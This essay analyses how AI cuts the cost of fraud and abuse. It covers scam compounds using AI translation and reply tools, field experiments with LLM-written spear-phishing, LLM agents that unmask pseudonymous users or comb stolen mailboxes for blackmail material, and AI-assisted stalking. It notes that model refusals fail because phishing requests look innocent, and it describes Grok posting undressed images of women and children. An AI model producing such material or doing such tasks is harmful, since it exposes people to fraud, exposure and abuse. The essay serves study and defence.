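AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series Frontline, based on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 scam victims and three dozen current and former scammers. One of the scammers, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, was an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar. Online he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and he had four days to make each target fall in love with her. He said that he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. AP's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) reports that he kept a photograph of injuries from a beating, which he said his employers gave him for underperformance.

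Koorimannil smuggled out records showing that he had targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month. Even working 19 hours a day for 30 days, he would have had about 41 seconds for each person, so most cannot have received much more than an opening message. If between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of the people he targeted eventually paid, the month produced between five and 50 victims.

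Such counts depend heavily on what they include. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and other scams. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI estimates that the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. That is far fewer than one man's 50,000, probably because unanswered messages don't count as interactions.

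Koorimannil could work at this rate because of software built on American AI models. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines two sets of such tools for C4ADS, a security research nonprofit that worked with AP on the investigation. One tool translates among more than 100 languages, and another combines 15 messaging platforms, suggests replies and helps scammers pass targets to one another. Di Girolamo relied on interviews, marketing material and the parts of the code he could inspect, so his report is better evidence of what the tools can do than of how much they add to a gang's income. Blockchain analysts working for AP found that buyers of the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but some of that money would have come in without AI.

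The tools also change whom a gang can put to work, because a worker no longer needs to share a language with the target. "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English," one insider told Gressel and colleagues. Koorimannil, whose first language is Malayalam, courted a pastry chef in Turkey and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan. Di Girolamo points out that translation widens the pool of people gangs can recruit as well as the pool they can defraud.

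AI also makes captives easier to manage. One tool takes random screenshots of workers' computers, and its makers advertised AI-generated reports on the workers' behavior. OpenAI found that users in the Cambodian network had used ChatGPT to help with job advertisements and with records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. So far, AI seems to have raised what a gang can earn from each captive and lowered the cost of recruiting and supervising one. Both effects give gangs a reason to want more captives.

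### Why people still take the money

The insiders agreed that extraction is a job for senior specialists. This stage is short, but a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The specialist has to improvise when the target hesitates, while colleagues keep the fake trading site convincing and launder the deposits. Extraction is also only part of the work of 13 percent of the staff, so replacing the specialists would save little, and a gang that wants to cut labor costs will start with the other 87 percent.

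At first, this limits how much automating the conversations can increase losses. If software delivered ten times as many trusting targets to the same few specialists, the specialists could not handle them all. They would probably choose the richest, so losses would grow more slowly than the number of people courted. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep extracting the money even after AI takes over the earlier stages.

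Their reasoning is persuasive when the victim has $200,000 but much less so when the victim has $800. No specialist would have had time for the poorer victim anyway, so a gang that lets software attempt the extraction risks only the cost of running the software. Gangs may therefore start by automating the extraction of small sums from people they used to drop.

### What automation could mean for the captives

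If software can do the typing, gangs may eventually stop trafficking people to do it. Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable, because AI keeps getting cheaper and police pressure makes compounds riskier to run. Ari Redbord of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs told AP that the industry may be heading toward no longer needing human scammers.

There was little sign of this in 2026. In February, The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) reported that AI was not yet reducing the number of people trafficked into Southeast Asia. In July, The Straits Times reported that the UN's migration agency had described a sharp rise in trafficking into the scam centers. This is hard to reconcile with Le's account of a shift toward willing workers. But Le's evidence comes largely from online job channels, where captives don't post their CVs,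 and some applicants are acting out of desperation. Willing and forced labor could both be growing, in different places.

Automation would not necessarily free the people already in the compounds. Cambodia's crackdown left thousands of scam workers stranded without money or papers, and Le reports that scam bosses tried to recruit them again because they already had the skills. A gang that replaced its captives with software would have no reason to pay to send them home, and it could still demand a ransom from their families. The people most likely to benefit are those whom recruiters would otherwise deceive in later years.

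Automation would also make the gangs harder to find. Investigators can spot compounds in satellite images. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking nonprofit, identified 25 in Myanmar that had appeared or grown significantly since a crackdown in late 2025, and AP verified images of them. Much of what outsiders know about the work inside comes from former workers, including Koorimannil, who brought his own records out with him. A fraud run by a few managers on rented servers would have no captives, so far fewer people could later describe it to outsiders.

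## Spear-phishing: the field experiment on 7,700 university email users

Romance-baiting takes weeks of conversation, but spear-phishing can succeed with a single email. Software can now research the target and write the email, which makes spear-phishing a good test of what happens when that labor becomes nearly free.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested personalized phishing on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They cite the security firm Barracuda Networks, which found that spear-phishing makes up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. An attack this effective would presumably be far more common if it took less work.

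### Four kinds of email

The university regularly sends its employees harmless phishing emails as training, and the researchers built their experiment into one of these rounds. All 7,741 employees first received a message announcing the training without exact dates. The test emails went out over two weeks, starting a week after the announcement. Anyone who clicked a link reached a page about recognizing phishing, and the researchers recorded the clicks anonymously.

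The software started with only a person's work email address. It searched the web for that address, summarized the results in a short profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote a personalized email. The researchers read every email before sending it, but only to remove inappropriate ones, and they found four.

The researchers found public information about 4,010 employees, or 52 percent, and assigned 3,310 of them to receive an AI-personalized email. For another 100, chosen at random, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote the emails by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else received either a fake password reset based on a template from earlier training or a generic email, written by GPT-4o, inviting them to take a staff survey.

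| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The researchers give the click rate for AI-personalized emails as 10.0 percent because they divide by emails sent instead of emails delivered. The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9 percent. AI did no better than people at writing a generic email, so its advantage came from researching each recipient, which used to be the part that took the most work.

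### How much personalization added

According to the abstract, AI personalization almost triples the click rate. The figure in the paper is 2.74, but this includes the 99 handwritten emails as well as the AI-written ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, gives a factor of 2.4.

Both figures compare different groups of people. The personalized emails went only to employees with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any. Those employees clicked on just 3.6 percent of the generic emails, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who had public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9 percent) led to a click.

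Among comparable people, AI personalization raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points, from 5.9 to 10.4 percent, a factor of 1.8. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a thousand. The size of the increase is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 7 points.

Even this comparison may favor the AI, because the generic emails may have been weak. The password reset email closely resembled ones from earlier training that staff had learned to recognize. Two rounds in 2024 had click rates of 5.3 percent among academic staff and 7.0 percent among other staff. A criminal with a new template might match those rates without personalizing anything.

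Other features of the experiment probably made the AI look less dangerous than it is. The staff had received training and knew that more was coming. The researchers used small open-weight models that run on a single graphics card and are far weaker than the leading commercial ones. They also had the university's spam filter let all their emails through, which helped the generic phishing, since a filter can learn to block one message sent to thousands of people but personalized messages all differ. When the researchers tested the filter on their attacks, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

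### Who clicked

Czybik and colleagues divided the people who received AI-personalized emails into three groups of similar size, according to the length of their profiles. People with short profiles clicked 12.7 percent of the time, those with medium profiles 12.1 percent, and those with the longest profiles only 6.3 percent. The researchers had expected more information to produce more persuasive emails.

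People with a large public presence clicked on generic emails nearly as often as the other two groups, at 5.5 percent compared with 6.0 percent, which suggests that they are not simply more careful. Personalization seems to have added about 7 percentage points to the click rate for people with short profiles, 5 for those with medium profiles and only 1 for those with long ones. These differences are rough because each group's rate for generic emails is based on 10 to 12 clicks.

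The researchers think the software handled long profiles badly. When it had only a few facts, it repeated them in the email, but when it had many, it paraphrased them and drifted onto other topics. Their measurements fit this explanation, but some of the differences are tiny. The typical email reused 17 percent of a long profile's words and 18 percent of a shorter one's, which hardly explains why the click rate halved. Most of the AI's emails were conference invitations or offers of collaboration, and another possibility is that professors with long profiles already receive more of these than they can read.

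The pattern may disappear if better software can use long profiles. In the experiment, having little information online did not protect people if a search for their address turned up something. An attacker working by hand would probably have started with the deans and well-known professors, and might never have reached a laboratory technician with a three-line staff page.

### What an extra click costs

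Personalizing emails for all 4,010 people cost about $120 ($100 for computing and $20 for web searches), or 3 cents per email. At the published rates, personalization added 6.1 percentage points, so each additional click cost $0.03 / 0.061, or about 49 cents. With the fairer difference of 4.5 points, each cost about 66 cents.

At 3 cents per message, the cost is 1,500 times Herley's limit of about $0.00002, which is far too expensive for the cheapest kind of spam. It can also be too expensive for a more profitable fraud. If a fraud earns 2 cents per generic message, the factor of 1.8 measured here would add only 1.6 cents, less than the 3 cents spent.

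The calculation changes when a click is worth more. The table below shows an attacker's expected earnings per email after the cost of personalization. It uses the click rates for employees with public information and assumes that seven minutes of human work costs about 85 cents, at $7.25 an hour.

| Value of a click | Generic email | Personalized by AI | Personalized by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
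| 50 cents | 2.9 cents | 2.2 cents | a loss of 72 cents |
| $3 | 17.6 cents | 28.2 cents | a loss of 12 cents |
| $10 | 58.5 cents | $1.01 | $1.58 |

Without AI, a personal email makes sense only if the target's click is worth more than about $4.60 to the attacker. AI lowers that threshold to about 66 cents. The newly exposed targets fall between these two values and might include a departmental secretary, the treasurer of a sports club or the bookkeeper of a small plumbing firm. Above about $5.90, a handwritten email still earns the most, so AI has the least effect on the most valuable targets, who were already worth writing to by hand.

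The upper limit of this group depends on what human work costs. An attacker who could earn only $2.25 an hour elsewhere would write by hand to anyone whose click was worth more than about $1.43, so AI would expose far fewer new people to him. If research and writing took 34 minutes instead of seven, the limit for an attacker who could earn $7.25 an hour would be about $22. Limited time also matters, because writing to all 7,741 employees by hand would have taken one person about 900 hours, which he might have put to better use.

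People in this group already received generic phishing, and about 6 in 100 clicked. Personalization raises this to about 10 in 100, a real increase in risk but a much smaller one than going from no attacks to constant attacks.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a forecast aimed at businesses, also predicts that attackers will target smaller companies. It argues that small and medium-sized companies no longer need to be individually valuable to be attacked, because an automated campaign can include them anyway. It offers no measurements of this, but simple arithmetic suggests that personalization raises the risk most for small firms. Suppose an attacker needs one click from anyone in the company, and employees click independently at the rates above. In a firm of five, the chance of at least one click rises from 26 percent with generic emails to 42 percent with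 AI-personalized ones. In a firm of 100, even generic emails would almost certainly get a click.

The price will probably fall further. Roodman and Bye measured how fast computing costs fall, and the slower of their rates is 4.7-fold a year. If costs fall at that rate for a year and search fees stay the same, an email would cost about one cent and an extra click about 23 cents.

### Why AI matched human experts in another experiment

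The handwritten emails at TU Braunschweig did more than twice as well as the AI's. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, found no such gap. They published their results in 2026 but ran the experiment in 2024, with 101 volunteers from university campuses and mailing lists. In the control group, 12 percent clicked on a link in an email adapted from ordinary spam. The rate was 54 percent both for an email by human experts and for fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that people could correct before sending.

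These percentages are very imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. The true rate for either the experts or the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent, so the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point difference between them. The handwritten emails in the field experiment went to more people, though still not many. Their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent, which is still clearly above the AI's.

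The experts also did different work in the two experiments. At TU Braunschweig, the researcher read about each recipient and wrote 100 separate emails. Heiding and colleagues wrote one email about an interdisciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in the expert group, changing little more than the name. Their automated emails could mention a person's own projects and collaborators. The study shows that AI using a lot of personal information can match people using very little, which is less impressive than matching an expert who has done the same research.

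The comparison is also less reliable because in 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version. The difference could be chance, or the larger link may have been harder to miss. If the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' email would have had a click rate below 54 percent without it.

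Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading commercial models of 2024, and their software kept searching until it had enough material. Participants were easy to find because they had stated their university and field when they signed up. The resulting profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent. The models at TU Braunschweig were much smaller and read only the first five search results. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles.

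The recipients differed too. Heiding's volunteers thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails, so they were expecting messages from strangers. The university's staff had just received a warning about phishing. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the 54 and 10 percent click rates, but not why the experts did better in one experiment and tied in the other.

Better models would probably close at least part of the gap in the field. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's 24.2 percent as an upper bound for AI, but the researcher had only two minutes to write an email, which seems a weak basis for a limit. If a current model could equal that rate for 3 cents, an extra click would cost about 16 cents. Attackers would then have no reason to write by hand unless a skilled person could do better with more time.

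Having a person check and correct the emails written by Heiding's software took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per email and had no measurable effect on clicks. Researching four targets and writing their emails entirely by hand took an average of about 34 minutes per target, while the software cost 4 cents in fees per target. Refusals by AI companies' models offered little protection, because a request for a phishing email can look innocent.

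### Which personal details convince people

Two studies from 2026 help explain why personalization sometimes works and sometimes backfires. In both, people rated phishing emails in a survey, so neither study measured what people do in their own inboxes.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers using information the workers supplied. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. More personal versions added the worker's name and job title, then their duties, and finally a coworker and a shared project. The workers knew all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and said what they would do with it.

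The average rating rose from 56.6 for the least personal emails to 64.3 for the most personal, and the share of responses choosing to open the link rose from 32 to 43 percent. Adding the coworker and the project made the clearest difference. Adding only a name, job title and duties had a smaller effect on people's stated willingness to click, and that effect could have been due to chance.

Participants' comments suggest that personal details make an email more convincing when they fit the person's work. About two thirds of the comments on personal details were favorable. Most of the others concerned details that were wrong or too vague. One email told someone to bring lesson plans, which that person doesn't write, and another mentioned an events team that didn't exist. People were also suspicious when a request came through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative,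 often because the participant expected such a request by phone or on the company's chat system. Requests to confirm a password also put people off, while offers of a gift or a favor usually made an email more convincing.

This may help explain the result for long profiles at TU Braunschweig. Francia's participants chose the facts themselves, so the facts were accurate and relevant. Software that collects facts from the web may find many that are outdated or about someone with a similar name. One correct detail about a current project is more useful to an attacker than a large amount of information, but it is often harder to find in public sources.

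Personalization also affected what people did when they didn't fall for the email. Among responses that rejected the link, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37 percent for the least personal emails to 28 percent for the most personal, while the share choosing to delete it, which doesn't warn colleagues, rose from 14 to 20 percent.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared AI-written emails based on strangers' public Instagram posts with real phishing emails from an industry database. Seventy people rated how suspicious the emails were on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Emails that seemed more personal and came from a more credible sender aroused less suspicion. Fake follow-ups to something the target had posted did especially well, while threats, romantic approaches and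 offers of a reward for information tended to do worse.

The same raters found the AI's emails even slightly less suspicious than harmless ones, which averaged 3.11. But the harmless emails came from the archives of Enron, an American company that collapsed in 2001, and old office correspondence may look odd to an outsider. The real phishing emails were also at a disadvantage, because the database included only those that someone had recognized and reported. More importantly, the raters were not the intended recipients, so they could judge whether an email sounded personal but not whether its details were true. They could not have noticed the mistakes that put off Francia's participants.

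Ratings are a poor guide to how many people will click. In 37 percent of responses to Francia's survey, participants chose to open a link in an email they knew to be phishing. That is more than three times the rate at which the university's staff clicked on AI-personalized emails. The surveys are more useful for comparing details. The field experiment offers only a little evidence on what recipients noticed, because just 19 people completed its questionnaire. Those who received the AI-personalized emails reported feeling little pressure to click, so advice to beware of urgent messages might not have helped them.

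### From a click to a loss

A click at TU Braunschweig led to a training page, so nobody knows how many of the people who clicked would have entered a password. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. Even a stolen password may be useless if the account also requires a physical login key, or if the thief cannot get money out of the account.

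Estimates of profit depend heavily on how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for this, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35 percent. They combined these rates with an industry estimate that a successful attack brings in $136. A click would then be worth 82 cents at the lowest rate, $3.20 at the median and $10.74 at the highest. The middle value falls within the newly exposed group at $7.25 an hour, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence about where most people fall.

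With the middle value, they estimate that a fully automated attacker makes $98 an hour more than the global average wage of $2.25. If the click rate is 10.4 percent instead of 54 percent, the gain shrinks to about $15. For someone who could earn the average American wage of $34.55, the lower rate turns a gain of $66 an hour into a loss of about $18. An attacker would also have to target about 66,000 people, rather than about 9,900, to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the software. These figures leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and the researchers acknowledge that this omission probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

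The value of a click also depends more on the recipient's job than on her savings. A student assistant's university account may give a thief nothing to sell, but a bookkeeper who believes a false invoice can send the money herself, even if the attacker doesn't have her password. This kind of fraud, called business email compromise, has the highest median losses in the FBI complaint data that Francia and colleagues cite. A correct detail about a coworker or a current project could be worth far more than 3 cents in such a fraud, but none of these experiments tested whether people would pay a false invoice.

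## Unmasking and blackmail: searching one person's data

The software at TU Braunschweig started with a work email address, which identified its target. Many people post online without giving their names. Someone who asks about a drinking problem under a Reddit username may also mention, over several years, her city, her trade and the age of her son. A stranger could identify her by combining these details, but it might take hours. Privacy scholars call this protection practical obscurity. The information is public, but it is safe in practice because piecing it together is too much work. Surden's paper court files had the same protection.

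A few details have always been enough to single someone out. By one well-known estimate, zip code, sex and date of birth uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. Most pseudonymous users have stayed unidentified because nobody had a reason to spend an afternoon working out who they were.

### Putting a name to a username

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. To check the agent's answers, they used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose names they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers had an LLM summarize each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. They did the same with two small groups of Reddit users.

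They also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. The researchers chose the 33 who had talked about their past research.

| Targets | Number | Correctly named | Wrongly named | Share of names that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
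| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 82% |

In the remaining cases the agent gave no name. The last row is the least certain because the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

Each profile cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per Hacker News user correctly named. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours, though they didn't time one. Three hours at the US minimum wage would cost about $22.

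### Why older methods needed tidy data

In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed they could match anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared lists of ratings and gave more weight to obscure films. It needed data that was already in list form, unlike most of what people write online.

An LLM can work from ordinary writing. In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the task into stages. Their software extracts facts about a person from their posts, searches a large collection of profiles for similar ones, and then compares the best candidates closely to verify a match. It also estimates its confidence in the match, so it can give no answer when confidence is low.

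The researchers used this software to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set it so that 99 percent of its matches would be correct, it found 45.1 percent of them, while a version of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent. The search stage alone found 4.4 percent, so close comparison made most of the difference.

The gap is much smaller on data that suits the older method. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the Netflix ratings and found that agents identified 79.2 percent of people in the hardest version of the task, compared with 56.0 percent for a classical method. So the main change is that an attacker no longer needs a convenient table of data, or the skill to build one.

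### Harder targets and wrong names

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test subjects, who had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages, were probably easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary risk. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, including those with people outside science, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent.

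That figure is also imperfect, since nobody could confirm the names or count the people the software missed. Wen and Li therefore built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best models correctly named 47 to 48 percent of them, and two of the five were open-weight. But these people, too, had posted a lot about themselves online.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the agent would identify fewer ordinary users but should not misidentify them more often. Even if they are right, a larger share of the names it gives would be wrong. The agent wrongly named 7 percent of the Hacker News users. If it also wrongly named 7 percent of a more careful group, and correctly named only 10 percent, about four in ten of its names would belong to bystanders.

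They also report that their software could find 9 percent of identifiable people, with 90 percent of its answers correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is much weaker than it sounds, because the software would have to wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. The experiment included about 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low an error rate.

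An attacker can make fewer mistakes by keeping only the names that the software reports with high confidence. For six of the model set-ups that Wen and Li tested, this raised the share of correct names from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. But a blackmailer may not bother, since a wrong name wastes only one message. The person he wrongly names may have to convince her husband that she never wrote the posts. Someone who publishes a stranger's address out of anger, as some stalkers do, may be even less careful.

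### Reading a stolen mailbox

A blackmailer who has broken into someone's computer knows whose it is but still has to find something the owner would pay to keep quiet. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an LLM could find such material in about half a million emails sent and received by 150 Enron employees.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee was writing to. It worked out that one man was discussing groceries with his wife and having an affair with a coworker. The model could combine hints from many messages, so this didn't have to be stated in any single email. The experiment was a demonstration and didn't measure how often the model would mistake a close friendship for an affair.

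Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. The researchers concluded in May 2025 that their attacks were "likely still too expensive to be profitable for adversaries for now." They expected this to change as prices fell.

Assuming a total cost of $3,000, reading cost $20 a mailbox and $3,000 per secret, since it found only one. About 19 months later, in December 2026, the same reading would cost about $260, or $1.70 a mailbox, if prices fell at Roodman and Bye's slower rate of 4.7-fold a year. At their average rate, it would cost about $50, or 35 cents a mailbox. If one victim in ten pays, the blackmailer would have needed about $30,000 from each payment to cover the cost of reading in 2025, but would need only $520 to $2,600 now.

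This leaves out the cost of breaking in, which can be large, but a gang that already has the files pays only to have them read.

The cost of finding a secret also depends heavily on where the software looks. Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million random web images for sensitive financial information. It found 12 such images, which cost more than $800 each at their estimate of a cent per image searched. Another model searched 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings for at most $15 and found three that clearly incriminated the company. Few firms have as much to hide as Enron did, but a private phone may well contain more personal secrets than an office mailbox from 2001.

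### Being believed and paid

Criminals already use AI to search stolen files, mostly in attacks on organizations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its Claude Code software to attack at least 17 organizations in a month. The AI analyzed stolen financial records to set the extortion demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The AI also wrote "profit plans," which included extorting individuals whose data was in the files. Anthropic doesn't report that the criminal extorted any of those individuals.

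In October 2026, Самусенко reported in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists") that a gang called TITAN claims to have its own AI for finding the files that would most damage a company's reputation. The gang says the system can process up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour. If all of that were text, the AI would have to read nearly 50 million tokens (word fragments) a second, so it probably skips most of the material. The gang also has a reason to exaggerate, since a frightened company may pay sooner.

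After finding a secret, a blackmailer still has to convince the victim that he has the material and that he will keep quiet once she pays. He can easily prove the first by sending a sample. He can't prove the second, because he can always keep a copy and come back for more. Many people might reasonably refuse for that reason, or decide they would rather tell their family themselves.

Some organizations do pay for silence. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, reports that one gang allegedly took $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of almost $7.7 million each. But a law firm's business depends on keeping its clients' secrets, and it has far more money than most individuals. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a nurse would pay $500 to hide an old forum account.

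Suppose a blackmailer unmasks pseudonymous accounts, one in ten of the people he identifies has something to hide, and one in ten of those pays him $500. If the software identifies 25 percent of its targets, as it did with the career-advice group, each profile brings in $1.25 on average. A search costs $1 to $4, so he would profit only near the bottom of that range. If the software identifies 3.4 percent, each profile brings in only 17 cents. If prices fell for another year at the slower rate, a search would cost between 21 and 85 cents, and the blackmail would be profitable at the 25 percent rate but not at 3.4 percent.

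The blackmailer also has to answer the victim's questions and haggle over the amount, and AI can reduce that work. Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reports that Russian hackers who tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company used AI to set the demand and negotiate. As with the Nigerian letter, the victim sends the money herself, so the blackmailer doesn't need a money mule.

### Making people harder to link

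If software can cheaply combine scattered details, an obvious safeguard is to leave fewer of them in public and stop strangers from collecting them in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports, though they didn't test these measures.

Their results do suggest that saying less helps. In one experiment, they split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and had the software match them. With 90 percent of its answers correct, it matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Starting over under a new name may not protect someone who writes a lot. When the researchers split active users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, the software matched about a third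 of the users with 99 percent of its answers correct.

Limits on bulk access would mainly hinder an attacker who wants to match thousands of accounts at once. They would do less to protect one chosen person, because the agent needs only her posts and an ordinary web search. They also can't protect data that has already been copied elsewhere. Lermen and colleagues got the Reddit comments for their study from publicly available archives, which Reddit can't recall. Some people are identifiable even without a search, because models were trained on information about them. Without web access, three open-weight models named 15 to 28 percent of the people in Wen and Li's artificial interviews.

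The evidence is better on removing details before publishing a document. The usual method, software that masks names and places, does little to prevent identification. Wen and Li applied it to 143 interviews that at least one model had identified, and 85 percent were still identified by at least one. An ordinary phrase about a job and a project, which contains no name to mask, is often enough to give someone away.

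Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, had an LLM find such phrases and rewrite them. They tested this on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose participants could be identified. After ordinary masking, three attacking models identified between 26 and 40 of the participants. After the best versions of the rewriting, they identified between zero and seven.

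Hiding participants' identities makes the interviews less useful to researchers. Li and colleagues measured how well a reader could still connect facts about a participant with what that participant said. Rewriting preserved 72 to 76 percent of these connections, compared with 96 percent for ordinary masking. A stricter method, which replaces words at random to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, prevented every identification at its strongest setting but preserved none of the connections. Future models may identify people the three tested models missed, and nobody can withdraw an interview that others have already downloaded.

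Ordinary users would lose something different if they shared less about themselves. A woman who asks for help with her drinking gets better advice if she mentions her job, her medication and her son, and her answers to others are more useful when she includes such details. Using a new name for every subject would protect her somewhat, but she would lose the friends and reputation she had built under the old one. Restricting bulk downloads would affect her much less, since she could still read and post as before. It would mostly burden researchers, including those who study harassment and fraud, so websites would need a way to give them access.

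None of this protects a private mailbox that a thief has already copied. Carlini and colleagues propose software that detects when a program on someone's computer is searching for personal information, which might stop a theft partway through. Deleting old messages is simpler and works against any reader, but people lose the letters and photographs they most want to keep.

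## Harassment: stalking, fake nude images and attacks on reputation

Publishing a secret ends a blackmailer's leverage, but it may be all a harasser wants. Because a harasser isn't after money, the difficulty of cashing out doesn't hold him back. Before AI, his main limits were his own time, skill and persistence, and the number of other people he could get to join in.

A long harassment campaign used to take a lot of work. Byron Cardozo spent 18 months harassing one former schoolmate and received a 70-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced for Extensive Cyberstalking and Threats Campaign*. Making fake sexual images also took skill, and harassers who lacked it had to ask for help. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on a request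 board of the anonymous forum 4chan and found that 86.1 percent were requests for a fake sexual image of a real person, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. Volunteers once made these images in Photoshop and now increasingly use AI. The threads date from late 2024 to September 2025, so many people still found it easier to ask a stranger than to use the software themselves.

### A stalker's chatbots

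James Florence, an IT worker from Massachusetts, harassed more than a dozen women he knew between 2008 and 2024. For most of that time he did the work himself. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted that by 2011 he was putting women's faces on other women's naked bodies. Around 2013 he filled a fake Facebook account in one victim's name with such images and sent friend requests to her classmates. Pupils who had seen the images teased her at school. In 2017 he advertised for casual sex on Craigslist while posing as another woman ("Victim 1" in the court papers).

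People who answer an ad like that expect a reply. In 2023 and 2024 Florence automated this kind of conversation by setting up at least three chatbots on two platforms under Victim 1's name, with details of her life and work. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

He still did nearly everything else by hand. He broke into women's accounts, stole their underwear, secretly photographed one of them and searched another's name about 1,100 times. He used at least 30 accounts against Victim 1 alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) reports that he used 62 accounts in all, on nearly 30 platforms.

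The chatbots replaced the work of recruiting helpers and keeping them interested. It is hard to tell how much harm this added. Victim 1 received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers, but Florence had also posted her details on at least 15 websites, and prosecutors didn't separate the contacts that came through the chatbots from those that came through the posts. Some strangers threatened to send fake images to her coworkers unless she made real ones, but those threats followed pictures Florence had posted by February 2023, months before the first chatbot.

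The U.S. Department of Justice also accused him of making some of the images with generative AI, which would have saved him editing time. But he had made fakes without it for more than a decade, and his persistence did not depend on it.

### Undressing people on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

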